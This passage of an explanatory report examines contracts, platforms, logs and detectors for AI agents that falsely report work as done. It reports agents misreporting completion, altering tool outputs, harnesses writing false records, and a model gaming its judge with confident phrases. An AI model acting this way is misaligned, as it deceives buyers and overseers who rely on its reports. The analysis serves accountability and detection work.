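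The rest of the clause also favours the buyer. The contractor must inspect its own supplies before offering them, keep complete records of those inspections and show them to the government. An AI vendor under a similar duty would have to check the work separately and record the result, rather than rely on its agent's report that the work was finished. The government may also inspect, but it has no duty to the contractor to do so, and its failure to inspect doesn't relieve the contractor of responsibility. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms instead make the customer responsible for checking.

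If one of the exceptions applies, the government can require the contractor to correct or replace the work at no extra cost, or to repay a fair part of the price. If the contractor does neither and doesn't fix that failure within ten days of notice, the government can pay someone else to do the work and charge the contractor. In the invoice example, the firm could choose between a partial refund of about $50 and a proper reconciliation worth $3,000. The clause leaves other legal remedies open but doesn't itself provide for the $40,000.

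Few private buyers could get these terms, because the government, unlike the accounting firm, writes its own contracts. The clause is also written for supplies, so it applies to an agent's office work only by analogy. A related Federal Acquisition Regulation rule, for orders under pre-negotiated federal contracts, repeats the wording on final acceptance for goods, but its paragraph on services omits that wording and leaves inspection to a quality plan in each order.

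### Contracts for AI agents in 2026

Large companies now hire consultants and technology firms, known as integrators, to build agents into their operations. *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (June 2026), a briefing from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes how these contracts adapt the older clauses. Some integrators charge hourly fees and promise no result, so the buyer bears most of the risk. Others charge a fixed price for a defined result, or share savings and overruns with the buyer. Integrators charge more when they promise results before they know whether they can achieve them.

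The acceptance test changes most when an agent does the work. An agent can do the same job well one day and badly the next, so one successful run proves little. Mayer Brown suggests testing the agent on agreed tasks and accepting it only if it reaches specified levels of accuracy and speed. The buyer should also test how the agent performs over time in live use.

This works well for common failures and poorly for rare, expensive ones. The $200 fee could cover a loss like the one in the invoice example at most once in 215 jobs. To be 95% confident that an agent causes such a loss less often than that, a buyer would have to run about 640 test jobs without one. A large company could do this, but the accounting firm, with one job a month, would need 53 years.

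A statistical test also allows some failures. If the contract requires the agent to get 98% of jobs right, an agent that falsely reports one job in a hundred as finished can meet the requirement. The buyer who lost $40,000 because of one of those false reports may then have no claim for breach, unless the contract also promises that each completion report is accurate.

Once the agent is in use, the contract can set performance targets. Mayer Brown lists completion rate, handoff rate to humans, rework rate, and how reliably the agent uses its tools. The first two measures can reward false reports. An agent that truthfully reports 900 invoices done and 300 left for a person lowers its completion rate and raises its handoff rate. If it falsely reports all 1,200 as done, both figures look perfect. The rework rate would reveal the failure only after someone had found it. A buyer can avoid much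 of this problem by calculating completion from the transcript rather than the agent's reports.

That requires access to the records. Mayer Brown advises buyers to secure the agent's logs, its record of tool use and the versions of the model it ran on, and to agree on retention periods that continue after the contract ends. Under the vendors' standard terms, the accounting firm may not even have the transcript.

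Mayer Brown recommends matching liability to control. An integrator that chose the model, designed the workflow and set up the agent would be liable for failures that reasonable design or monitoring could have prevented. That would probably include the skipped invoices, because a program could have counted them. If the buyer insisted on a particular model against the integrator's advice, the integrator would want relief from liability for failures that followed. Integrators also ask for relief when the buyer fails to supply data or access. The firm would grant it only if the integrator gave prompt notice and showed that the buyer's failure caused the problem.

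It is often harder to tell who has control than this suggests. Mayer Brown assumes that the buyer gets its AI tools directly from their providers, while the integrator only assembles them. If the model's report of its work is false, the integrator can blame the model, which it doesn't control, and the model's provider can rely on its standard disclaimers, so the buyer may not recover its loss under either contract.

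Integration contracts have also kept liability caps. According to Mayer Brown, they often waive claims for consequential loss and cap other liability based on fees, with exceptions and higher "super caps" for certain claims. Mayer Brown acknowledges that fees may be small compared with the harm an agent can cause, and that neither side can model the risk well. Even buyers with lawyers and large budgets therefore often bear the losses from relying on bad work. Their main advantages over the accounting firm are testing, records and the right to have the work redone.

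### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025.

Seven weeks later, a journalist contacted the department with a welfare academic's concerns about the report. According to letters and emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations under freedom-of-information law (*Documents released under FOI*), the report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she confirmed do not exist. It also appeared to misuse a real article, citing it in support of a design principle when the article argued against the kind of system under review. Paoli (2025)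 adds that the report contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance that its use of generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had approved AI tools for analysing computer code. It objected that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references without saying that AI was the cause.

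On 8 September the department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment, A$97,587.11 including tax. It argued mainly that the payment depended on a final report of professional quality. It also cited Deloitte's admission that staff had not followed the firm's policy on telling clients about AI use. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's value. In a letter of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

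The refund followed from a condition attached to one payment, so the department did not have to prove that it had lost money or that the report's conclusions were wrong. Deloitte maintained throughout that the conclusions were right, and its corrected version left the findings and recommendations unchanged. The condition made the claim simple, but it also made the amount depend on the payment schedule rather than the harm. If the last instalment had been 5% of the price, the same argument would have supported a refund of only 5%.

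The released letters contain no claim for losses from relying on the report. Such a claim would have been harder to make, since the department would have had to show what it did differently because of the false citations. Deloitte's letters carry a notice that a scheme under Australian professional standards law limits the firm's liability.

A false citation resembles a false report that work is finished, because a footnote implies that somebody found the source. But Deloitte, a human firm, put its name to the citations, and it had a reputation to protect and future government work to win. The department could also apply public pressure that few customers could match. A firm that pays an AI vendor $200 a month could make the same argument about a conditional payment only if its contract included one, and most subscriptions don't include one.

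### How Upwork and Fiverr pay for work

Upwork and Fiverr are online marketplaces where businesses and individuals hire freelancers. Most users can't negotiate the terms, but both platforms hold money back until the client has had a chance to review the work.

On a fixed-price Upwork contract, the client deposits money before work begins, and Upwork holds it in escrow. According to Upwork's *What happens to the money I deposit for future milestone payments?*, the client can fund the whole contract or just the first milestone, a stage of the work with its own price. Upwork warns freelancers that it can't help them recover payment for a milestone the client never funded.

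Under Upwork's *Review and pay for fixed-price contracts and milestones*, the client has 14 days after the freelancer submits the work to pay or request changes. If the client does neither, Upwork treats the work as approved and releases the money. If the client requests changes through the platform, Upwork holds the payment until the freelancer resubmits, and a new 14-day period begins. The period therefore starts when the freelancer claims to have finished, whether or not the claim is true.

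If the client refuses to pay, the freelancer can file a dispute. Under Upwork's *How to respond if a freelancer files a payment dispute*, the client has five calendar days to answer, or the freelancer gets the money. Upwork reviews both sides' evidence and proposes a nonbinding settlement, usually within two days, and each side has two days to accept. If they still disagree, they have seven days to agree to arbitration and pay for it.

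An outside company called Brief arbitrates the dispute, and its decision is final. The parties usually split the fee, although Upwork pays part of it on contracts above $20,000. If neither side wants arbitration, the client gets the escrowed money back. If only one side pays for it, that side gets the money without a ruling on the work. In a dispute over $200, the result may depend more on who is willing to pay for arbitration than on whether the work was done.

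Fiverr gives the client less time, completing an order automatically three days after delivery if the client does nothing, or 14 days if the order involves shipping. The client can extend the review more than once, by up to five days each time, but has to know there is a reason to. An accounting firm that trusts a report that all invoices were reconciled would probably let the three days pass.

Under Fiverr's *How order disputes work for clients*, a client can ask to cancel an order while it is still active. The freelancer has 48 hours to respond, and Fiverr cancels the order if they don't. Fiverr can also cancel an active order itself if it confirms a "false or empty delivery", which is close to false completion. Once the order is complete, the client must go to Customer Support, which presumes the order is valid and reviews requests more strictly as time passes. Customer Support can still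 cancel the order on clear evidence, such as missing requirements or an obvious mismatch with what the freelancer offered.

A client who cancels loses the right to use the delivered work. In the invoice example, the firm would have to give up the 900 reconciled invoices to recover its fee, so a partial refund might suit it better. Clients of Fiverr Pro's managed services have a further 14 days after completion to request a refund if an eligible order did not meet their expectations. Fiverr pays these refunds as credit towards future orders.

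### What hourly protection covers

For hourly work, Upwork lets clients dispute a week's hours from Monday to Friday of the following week. An Upwork specialist reviews the freelancer's work diary and normally decides within seven days of the complaint. The dispute can only be about the hours, so a client who is unhappy with the quality of the work has to take it up with the freelancer.

Upwork also protects freelancers' pay, on conditions set out in *How Hourly Payment Protection works for freelancers*. The freelancer must record the time with Upwork's desktop program, which takes screenshots, and add notes describing the work. The screenshots must relate to the contract and show enough activity. The protection does not cover idle time, hours added by hand or hours above the contract's weekly limit.

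Upwork's hourly procedure protects freelancers from clients who deny that they worked, but it doesn't protect clients from unfinished work. A bookkeeper who actually worked 30 hours on 900 invoices and then claimed to have done 1,200 could keep the pay for all 30 hours. The bookkeeper's work diary, like an agent's transcript, records activity. It could help show that the bookkeeper never opened the other 300 invoices, but Upwork doesn't check for that under its hourly procedure.

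| | Upwork, fixed price | Upwork, hourly | Fiverr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before silence releases the money | 14 days after submission | Monday to Friday after the billing week | 3 days after delivery, 14 if shipped |
| Who decides a dispute | The parties, then an outside arbitrator | An Upwork specialist | The parties, then Fiverr Customer Support |
| Can the client object to unfinished work? | Yes | No, only to the hours | Yes |
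| Position on day 60 | Money released on day 14 | Refund only if the freelancer agrees | Possible, but Fiverr presumes the order valid |

Both platforms would normally have released the money weeks before day 60, when the client in the invoice example finds the duplicates. For hourly work, Upwork lets clients request a refund of payments up to 365 days old, but the freelancer can refuse. Upwork can't force the return of money that has left the platform. On fixed-price contracts, Upwork may offer mediation and then arbitration even when it holds no money in escrow, and one side can get a binding decision by paying the whole fee. A client who finds out late that a report was false might use this route if the case qualifies.

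These procedures deal only with the price of the work, so none would recover the $40,000. The platforms also accept little responsibility for such losses. ConductAtlas reports that Upwork caps its liability at $2,500 or the fees it kept over the previous six months, whichever is less. For a client paying a freelancer $200 a month, that cap would be well below $1,200.

### Dispute results and ratings

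Neither platform's rules show how often clients win. Upwork's transparency report for 2025 gives figures for appeals against suspensions but not for payment disputes (Upwork, 2026). The nearest evidence is from eBay disputes. *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (2021) examined 72,023 of them from 2010 to 2019 in which an arbitrator ruled clearly for one side, and sellers won 59.6%. The sample excludes settlements, withdrawn complaints and cases that one side lost by not responding. Judging a reconciliation also requires understanding the books, which is harder than checking whether a parcel arrived, as an eBay arbitrator can often do. The figure suggests that buyers can't count on winning, but it is a poor estimate for freelance work and even less reliable for work done by agents.

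Ratings are supposed to reduce the need for disputes. A freelancer with a good rating gets more work, and one who lies about a job risks losing that rating. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites research showing that even a small early gain in reputation can have a large long-term effect on a worker's prospects. That gives freelancers a strong reason to care about their ratings, but it makes them honest only if dishonest work lowers those ratings.

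Ratings have become a weaker signal over time. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation inflation*, argue that clients don't like to harm the person they rate, so they give above-average scores, which raises the average and makes any lower score more harmful. In an earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), they attributed at least 35–45% of the rise in scores on one marketplace to lower standards, and some of the rest to greater satisfaction. Clients were candid when the marketplace collected feedback privately, but their scores began to inflate once the feedback became public.

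*Trustworthiness in Enterprise Crowdsourcing* (2018) found a correlation of about 0.25 between Upwork workers' ratings and their task scores, so ratings account for roughly 6% of the variation in those scores. Choosing workers rated 4.5 or higher made almost no practical difference compared with choosing at random. Nearly all the Upwork workers had high ratings, so the study may understate how useful ratings are for spotting the worst workers. Upwork reports that customers found its scores and badges hard to interpret and not consistently related to performance. It is rebuilding the system, partly to provide clearer signals about AI agents.

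None of this research measures whether ratings deter false completion. They probably do not when the falsehood is well hidden, because clients usually rate a freelancer when the work closes. The accounting firm would have given its rating weeks before anyone found the duplicates. A bookkeeper who skipped 300 invoices and wrote a confident report might well have received five stars, perhaps more easily than one who admitted to leaving work unfinished.

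### Rules for work done by AI

Fiverr and Upwork both allow freelancers to use AI and hold them responsible for the result. Fiverr makes freelancers fully accountable for what they deliver. They don't always have to disclose their tools, but they must comply if a client explicitly asks for work without AI. In a dispute, Fiverr considers whether the delivery contains clear mistakes or hallucinations. If it finds that a freelancer deceived the client about how the work was done, it may cancel the order, refund the client in full and permanently suspend the freelancer. Eurofound reports that Upwork's rules on generative AI also put responsibility on the worker.

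Upwork has gone further by letting agents use the platform directly. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), its terms for an invitation-only test, effective June 30, made users responsible for everything their agents did, as if the users had done it themselves. Messages and proposals written by an agent had to carry a label. Agents could not move money or finalise contracts, so the user had to log in and confirm those actions.

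On August 10, Upwork (2026) opened its agent connection to all clients and freelancers. A freelancer's agent can now submit completed milestone work, and each connection runs through a verified account under the usual escrow and dispute rules. Upwork doesn't let agents move money themselves, but if an agent submits unfinished work as complete and the client doesn't respond within 14 days, Upwork releases the payment.

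The rules at least identify who is responsible. The client can pursue the freelancer, who can't use the agent's mistake as a defense. Like the accounting firm, the freelancer must then deal with an agent vendor whose terms disclaim the result and cap the vendor's liability. A freelancer probably has less money than an accounting firm to absorb the loss.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

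Hiring an AI agent most resembles hiring a contractor or freelancer early in the transaction. In both cases the buyer can't watch the work, the worker's own report prompts the payment, and the right to object can expire before a hidden fault appears. Acceptance tests, inspection records and refunds can therefore work for agents much as they do for people.

The comparison with human workers is weaker where the arrangement depends on the worker's fear of consequences. A freelancer has a name, a rating and future earnings to lose. An agent has none of these, and a vendor can rename it or launch a copy after a bad month. In *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick find that cooperation can survive even when people online can easily escape a bad reputation by taking a new identity, if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have proved themselves.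 For a person, that might mean months of badly paid work. A vendor could put a new agent through hundreds of small jobs in days, so the same penalty would deter the vendor much less. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes verified identities for agents, along with escrow refunds for disputed work, but a verified identity helps only if a vendor can't easily get another.

The companies behind the agent can be identified, and a buyer can hold them to their record. This could work better than rating freelancers one at a time. Copies of an agent that run on the same model probably behave alike in many ways, so a buyer can learn something about all of them from a few hundred tests. The wide differences between models in the tests by Smyth and colleagues suggest this. But the record becomes outdated when the developer changes the model, and a vendor can switch to another model without changing the product's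 name. Buyers would need to know which model did the work and have recent figures for it.

Volume is a harder problem. Review periods make sense if a client can check a delivery in the time allowed. If checking one invoice takes two minutes, checking 1,200 takes 40 hours, or one working week. An employee working full time could finish within Upwork's 14 days but not Fiverr's three. If an agent delivered a reconciliation of that size every day, the employee would fall another four days behind each working day. The client would stay silent because it had no time to check, and the platform would still count the silence as approval.

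## Proving that the work was not done

All of these remedies require someone to show that the completion report was false. In the invoice example, the accounting firm has to prove that the agent never opened 300 of the 1,200 invoices. A single log entry can show that an agent opened a file, but the firm needs a complete record of everything the agent opened, because otherwise the vendor can answer that the agent opened the other 300 and the log missed them.

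*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives three possible outcomes for checking a claim against records: the records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable. One proven exception contradicts a claim that an agent did something every time. But if the exception is a missing log entry, the log must be complete to prove it. By that standard, a complete log with no entry for one invoice would disprove an agent's report that it opened them all, but the same gap in an incomplete log would leave the dispute unresolved.

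### Who writes and keeps the evidence

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | Who could alter or delete it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The vendor | The vendor, sometimes the agent | Which invoices the agent opened |
| Delivered books and changed files | The firm and the client | Anyone who edits them later | Which invoices have no matching order or payment |
| Access log of the system that stores the invoices | The storage company or the firm's IT staff | Whoever runs that system | Which invoices the agent's account fetched |
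| Bank records | The bank | The bank | That the client paid some bills twice |

The transcript is the most detailed of these, but the vendor's software writes it. An agent's harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, also records what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness wrote the record.

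A sealed record can still be false. In a hash chain, each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so later edits show up. When the researchers made one harness write false entries as it ran, its hash chain still passed the check in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the record afterwards. Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects some of a model's tool calls, and in 19 of 28 runs its saved record omitted both the rejected calls and the rejection.

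Agents sometimes also alter what their tool calls return. According to Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed when it investigated a break-in by AI agents at the AI platform Hugging Face.

People and models often miss such changes even when they read a transcript closely. Dai and colleagues changed one entry in each of 115 records. The most discriminating model they tested flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals, and a panel of human readers flagged 37% and 10%. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the record with a second one kept outside the harness worked far better, exposing 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 clean records.

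That second record was mainly a log of the messages between the harness and the model, and it matched the model provider's stored copy exactly. In the invoice example, the developer is a separate company that receives every message the vendor's harness sends to the model. If the developer keeps those messages, its copy could confirm or contradict the vendor's transcript. If the vendor is also the developer, the buyer does not have this second source.

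Outside services could provide evidence of what an agent did. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that each service an agent calls issue a signed receipt. If the firm stored its invoices with such a service, receipts for only 900 of them would be strong evidence that the agent did not read the rest, though not conclusive, since it might have read copies elsewhere. An empty receipt log looks the same whether an agent did nothing or worked through services that issue no receipts.

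### Work done and results achieved

The firm could ask for its fee back using only the transcript, which shows that the agent skipped 300 invoices. To claim the $40,000, it also needs the bank records and a way to show that the duplicates were among the skipped invoices.

Genuine evidence can also prove less than a report claims. In one coding session studied by Yang and colleagues, an agent ran a real health check and reported that a system was "deployed and healthy", but the check had covered an older version and the new one was not yet running. In another session, an agent ran a code checker, kept only the line stating that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean". A later check found an error. An arbitrator shown either result might well accept the report, so it matters whether the evidence covers the same version, files and conditions as the claim.

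Computer programs can check some claims without judgement, such as whether an agent opened every file in a folder. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues wrote programs to check whether agents had followed rules such as getting a customer's confirmation before changing an order. In simulated customer service, the programs caught a violation in only 18% of the runs that contained one, often because the customer's consent appeared only in ordinary conversation. When the researchers had agents record consent and similar facts in a fixed format, the figure rose to 60%. A vendor could have its harness write one structured entry for each invoice opened, which would make the report in the example easy to check.

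### How FaithDetector works

Most reports contain claims that no simple program can check. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, compares such claims with the agent's records. It receives the full report, along with the conversation and tool records that preceded it. The researchers withhold everything later, including any complaint from the user, because that would give away the answer.

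FaithDetector first picks out the claims that the records could confirm or contradict. It then looks for the relevant records and runs checks based on the errors the researchers had found in earlier reports. It checks whether the record shows the number or test result the agent reported, whether the evidence concerns the right file and version, whether the agent finished everything it claimed to, and whether the observations support its explanation of a fault. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the passage, the evidence and its reasons. In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, and FaithDetector found that the code used a "Load more" button.

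The researchers compared its labels with the human annotations behind their 37.24% figure, on 2,356 claims from 409 of those reports. For the baseline, they gave the same model the same records and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Flags that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
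| Faithful claims it left unflagged | 97.76% | 95.83% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two kinds of claim, here 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones. FaithDetector missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, which is hard to see from the average because the higher score for faithful claims raises it.

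The test left out claims that the annotators could not settle from the records, and a real dispute may well depend on such a claim. All the reports also came from coding sessions in public repositories, so the scores may not hold for bookkeeping.

### Why confident reports mislead model judges

A cheaper approach is to have a language model read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on customer-service conversations, with several sets of instructions, and measured how often a judge would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. No combination of judge and instructions scored above 0.65, and giving the judges the full task specification hardly helped.

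The judges appeared to treat confident language as evidence. When an agent failed, they rated the conversation as more complete if the agent announced success than if it admitted failure. In a second set of tests, the agents wrote no closing message, and the judges instead favored long sequences of actions.

The five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind current models, and newer ones may do better. Advani also trained a simple program on word patterns. When it flagged a tenth of the conversations for review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half of its flags were false alarms. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both the programs and the judges in 20–25% of cases.

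A model can also learn to exploit a judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a language model to predict what a website, terminal or other system would return to an agent, and used a second model to judge the predictions. The first model began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. To counter this, the paper based a tenth of the reward on a program that checked correctness, required exact matches where only one answer was possible, and hid the model's reasoning from the judge. The model was simulating systems, not reporting its own work, but a judge that rewards such phrases in a simulation might also reward them in a completion report.

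### What a 93% accurate checker would get wrong

Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 reports and correctly judges 93% of the true ones and 93% of the false ones. In the first case, 372 reports are false, roughly matching the share of coding reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim. In the second case, 50 are false. The table gives the average results.

| | 372 false reports | 50 false reports |
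|---|---|---|
| False reports caught | 346 | 46.5 |
| False reports missed | 26 | 3.5 |
| True reports wrongly flagged | 44 | 66.5 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 11% | 59% |

The checker is equally accurate in both cases, but the second has many more true reports that it could wrongly flag. Most of its flags are wrong whenever fewer than 7% of reports are false. If a vendor made its agent more honest, a larger share of its refunds would therefore go to buyers who had received honest reports.

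Wrong refunds may be acceptable if they are small. If the vendor returned the $200 fee after every flag, wrong refunds in the second case would cost it $13.30 a job, which it could cover by raising its price about 7%. But if it automatically paid the full $43,000 from the invoice example, wrong payments would cost about $2,860 a job. Automatic refunds therefore make sense for fees, while larger claims need a person to examine the records. That person would read 113 flagged reports instead of all 1,000, though buyers whose false reports the checker missed would still need a way to complain.

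The 93% in this example is an assumption, not FaithDetector's error rate. Many combinations of missed false claims and wrongly flagged true ones could produce a macro-F1 of 93.06%, so neither rate can be calculated from that score alone. FaithDetector's published rates are also per claim, and its test reports averaged about six claims each. It wrongly flagged 2.2% of faithful claims. If those errors were independent, it would flag at least one claim in about 13% of honest six-claim reports, nearly twice the 7% assumed here. A contract could reduce this problem by making the refund depend on one important claim, such as the number of invoices opened.

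### When the record is missing

In most civil cases the claimant must prove its claim, so the firm usually loses if the evidence is gone. It can ask a court to order the vendor to hand over the transcript, but the transcript may no longer exist by then. In US federal courts, a company must preserve records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it then loses electronic records, a judge can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable only if the company intended to keep them from the other side. A vendor that routinely deletes transcripts after 30 days and first hears of the problem on day 60 has probably done nothing wrong.

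The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months under Article 19 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Deployers will have the same duty under Article 26 (European Commission, *Article 26*). Six months would cover the sixty days in the invoice example, but an agent that reconciles invoices probably isn't high-risk. A July 2026 amendment also postponed these duties. Zhao gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit assessment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Neither article requires companies to give the logs to a customer with a claim, and technical standards for what the logs should contain were still drafts in September 2026.

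The EU's new product liability rules do more for claimants. Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted* explains that a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This would help the family whose agent erased its photographs, since the vendor probably holds the only transcript. It would not help the accounting firm, because the rules exclude its kind of loss. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added disclosure rules for claims based on fault. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October 2026 that EU lawmakers were split over reviving such legislation.

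A contract can reverse the burden of proof without new law. Under the scheme proposed by Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, the provider keeps the transcript, but after each recorded step its software sends the user a signed fingerprint of everything recorded so far. A user who files a claim posts a bond, which the provider receives if the claim fails. The provider then has three days to send the transcript to an independent verifier. If the transcript is missing or doesn't match the fingerprint, the provider pays as if it had broken its promise. In their tests, the recording added less than a tenth of a second per tool call and less than a cent in fees per session.

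Some vendors would pay after losing a record by accident. Zhao warns against treating a lost log as proof of a violation, and *ClaimReceipt* (2026) recommends reaching no verdict when evidence is missing. Both are right that a missing record doesn't prove a violation, but someone still has to bear the loss when the facts are unknown. The vendor is the better choice, because it can back up the transcript cheaply and the firm may never have had a copy. The scheme doesn't protect the firm if the harness records falsely from the start, because the fingerprints would match the false record. To guard against that, the firm would still need a record from the developer or another outside company.

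## Payment by result and escrow

A buyer that still holds its money is better off than one that has to prove a claim and then collect on it. Some vendors therefore charge only when a job succeeds, and some payment systems hold the fee until someone approves the work. In both cases a person or program has to decide whether the agent succeeded, and a false completion report can mislead them just as it misleads a buyer.

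### What Intercom charges for

Under payment by result, a fee is due only when a defined result counts as achieved. Customer-service vendors offer the clearest examples. Intercom sells Fin, an agent that answers customers' questions for other businesses. Fin resolves more than one million conversations a week, according to Stripe, the payments company that handles its billing. Intercom's head of pricing told Stripe that buyers in 2023 were reluctant to pay for something that might not work.

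Intercom charges the deployer of Fin $0.99 per outcome, with at most one outcome per conversation. The main kind of outcome is a resolution, which Intercom counts when the customer confirms that the answer helped, for example by writing "Ok thanks", or leaves without asking for more help. It treats 24 hours of silence after Fin's last answer as a resolution.

Suppose an airline used Fin, and the agent failed to issue a refund that a passenger had asked for. The fee would depend on what the agent told the passenger and what the passenger did next.

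| What happens | Intercom's fee |
|---|---|
| Fin admits that it can't issue the refund and escalates to a person | $0 |
| Fin falsely confirms the refund and the passenger thanks it | $0.99 |
| Fin falsely confirms the refund and the passenger is silent for 24 hours | $0.99 |
| Fin falsely confirms the refund and the passenger later returns to the same conversation for help | $0, because Intercom removes the charge |
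| Fin falsely confirms the refund and the passenger later phones the airline | $0.99 |

The last row follows from the wording of the rules, which remove the charge only when the customer comes back to the same conversation. If the passenger starts a new conversation and Fin resolves the problem there, Intercom could charge a second $0.99 for the same refund.

Intercom also charges the deployer $0.99 when a customer is annoyed by Fin's answer and leaves. It doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person, and it advises deployers to set up rules that make this more likely. This helps with customers who can tell that the answer was bad, but not with a passenger who wrongly believes that the refund is on its way and so has no reason to be frustrated.

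These rules make the vendor bear the cost when the agent openly fails, which is better for the deployer than paying for every conversation. They protect the deployer much less against false reports of completion. A false report earns Intercom $0.99 if the passenger never returns to the conversation, and at worst $0, the same as an honest escalation. Intercom could still lose a customer that notices too many false confirmations, but the billing rules contain no penalty for them.

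The removal of the charge is generous in one respect, since it applies even in a later billing period. A passenger who waits three weeks for the refund and then reopens the conversation still cancels the fee. Few review periods on freelance platforms last that long.

Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* lists some less obvious charges. Intercom still charges for a resolution if one of the deployer's own employees closes the conversation after Fin has answered, provided that the customer hadn't asked for more help. It can also charge after a customer has asked for a person, if the deployer has told Fin to collect information first and the customer stops replying without providing it. Deployers can look up every conversation that produced a charge, so an airline could compare those conversations with its refund records.

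Fin also screens sales prospects. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin classifies a prospect as meeting the deployer's criteria and routes the prospect accordingly, and $0.99 when it classifies the prospect as not meeting them. Intercom's own software therefore determines which fee Intercom earns. If Fin wrongly qualifies a prospect, the deployer pays the higher fee and also pays for the salesperson's wasted time.

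### Stricter and looser definitions of a result

Zendesk, a competitor, waits longer and adds a check. Since May 18, 2026, it has had a language model read the conversation 72 hours after the customer's last message. If the model finds that the agent satisfactorily resolved the request, Zendesk counts a "verified resolution" and deducts it from the deployer's prepaid allowance. If not, it counts a "contained resolution", which is free. Zendesk also doesn't charge when a human finishes the job.

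Zendesk criticises vendors that charge for "a conversation that simply ends". Its own check probably removes charges for many customers who gave up. The check is less suited to detecting false completion because its model evaluates the text of the conversation, not the deployer's database. Advani found that confident wording can mislead such judges. Zendesk also sells the agent, runs the check and earns more when a conversation passes.

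Sierra negotiates with each customer which outcomes the customer pays for. Its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* gives examples such as a resolved support conversation, an upsell or a prevented cancellation. Sierra usually charges nothing if the agent doesn't resolve the conversation or has to escalate it. For simple work, such as greeting and routing customers, it may charge per conversation regardless of the result.

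A prevented cancellation is harder to fake than a resolved conversation, because the deployer can check in its own records whether the customer is still subscribed a month later. An airline could similarly agree to pay only for refunds that appear in its database. If the agent falsely confirmed a refund, the vendor would then lose the fee instead of the airline, and neither side would have to prove what the agent did.

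The same choice arises with the 1,200 invoices. A $200 fee comes to about 17 cents an invoice. The table shows what the accounting firm would owe under three possible contracts.

| What the contract counts as a result | Fee owed |
|---|---|
| The agent reports that it reconciled the invoice | $200 |
| The transcript shows that the agent opened the invoice | $150 |
| Nobody finds an error in the whole batch within 90 days | $0 |

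The 90-day contract protects the firm most, but the vendor would lose its whole fee over one honest mistake and would charge more for that risk. The vendor would also have to trust the firm not to invent errors. Paying by the transcript is cheaper and would have caught this failure, but it would miss an agent that opened every invoice and matched half of them wrongly.

A contract that pays only for reconciled invoices also pays the vendor nothing when its agent warns that an invoice can't be reconciled, even though such warnings are part of what the firm is buying. Intercom charges the full $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the deployer set up to end with a handover to a person. The accounting firm could similarly pay 17 cents for every invoice that the agent either reconciles or flags with a stated reason. It would then have to guard against an agent that flags everything, perhaps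 by checking a sample of the flags.

Fees are a small part of the problem in customer service, too. False successes made up about 10% of all runs in Advani's airline and retail tests. At that rate, 1,000 conversations would include about 100 false successes, for which Intercom could charge at most $99. An airline would probably spend far more on staff to deal with those 100 customers.

### Escrow under the Agentic Risk Standard

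Under payment by result, the vendor usually counts the results and sends the bill. Under escrow, a third party holds the money. In *Quantifying Trust*, published in April 2026, Hua and colleagues propose a version of escrow for agents called the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for who may move which money, and when.

The buyer, or the buyer's assistant agent, requests a job, and the vendor's agent does the work. An evaluator then decides whether the work meets the agreed conditions. Some jobs also have an underwriter, a company that accepts a defined risk in return for payment. One company could not easily play all these roles without a conflict of interest, but the standard lets the parties choose the evaluator.

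A job proceeds in this order:

1. The buyer describes the task and offers a fee. The two sides negotiate.
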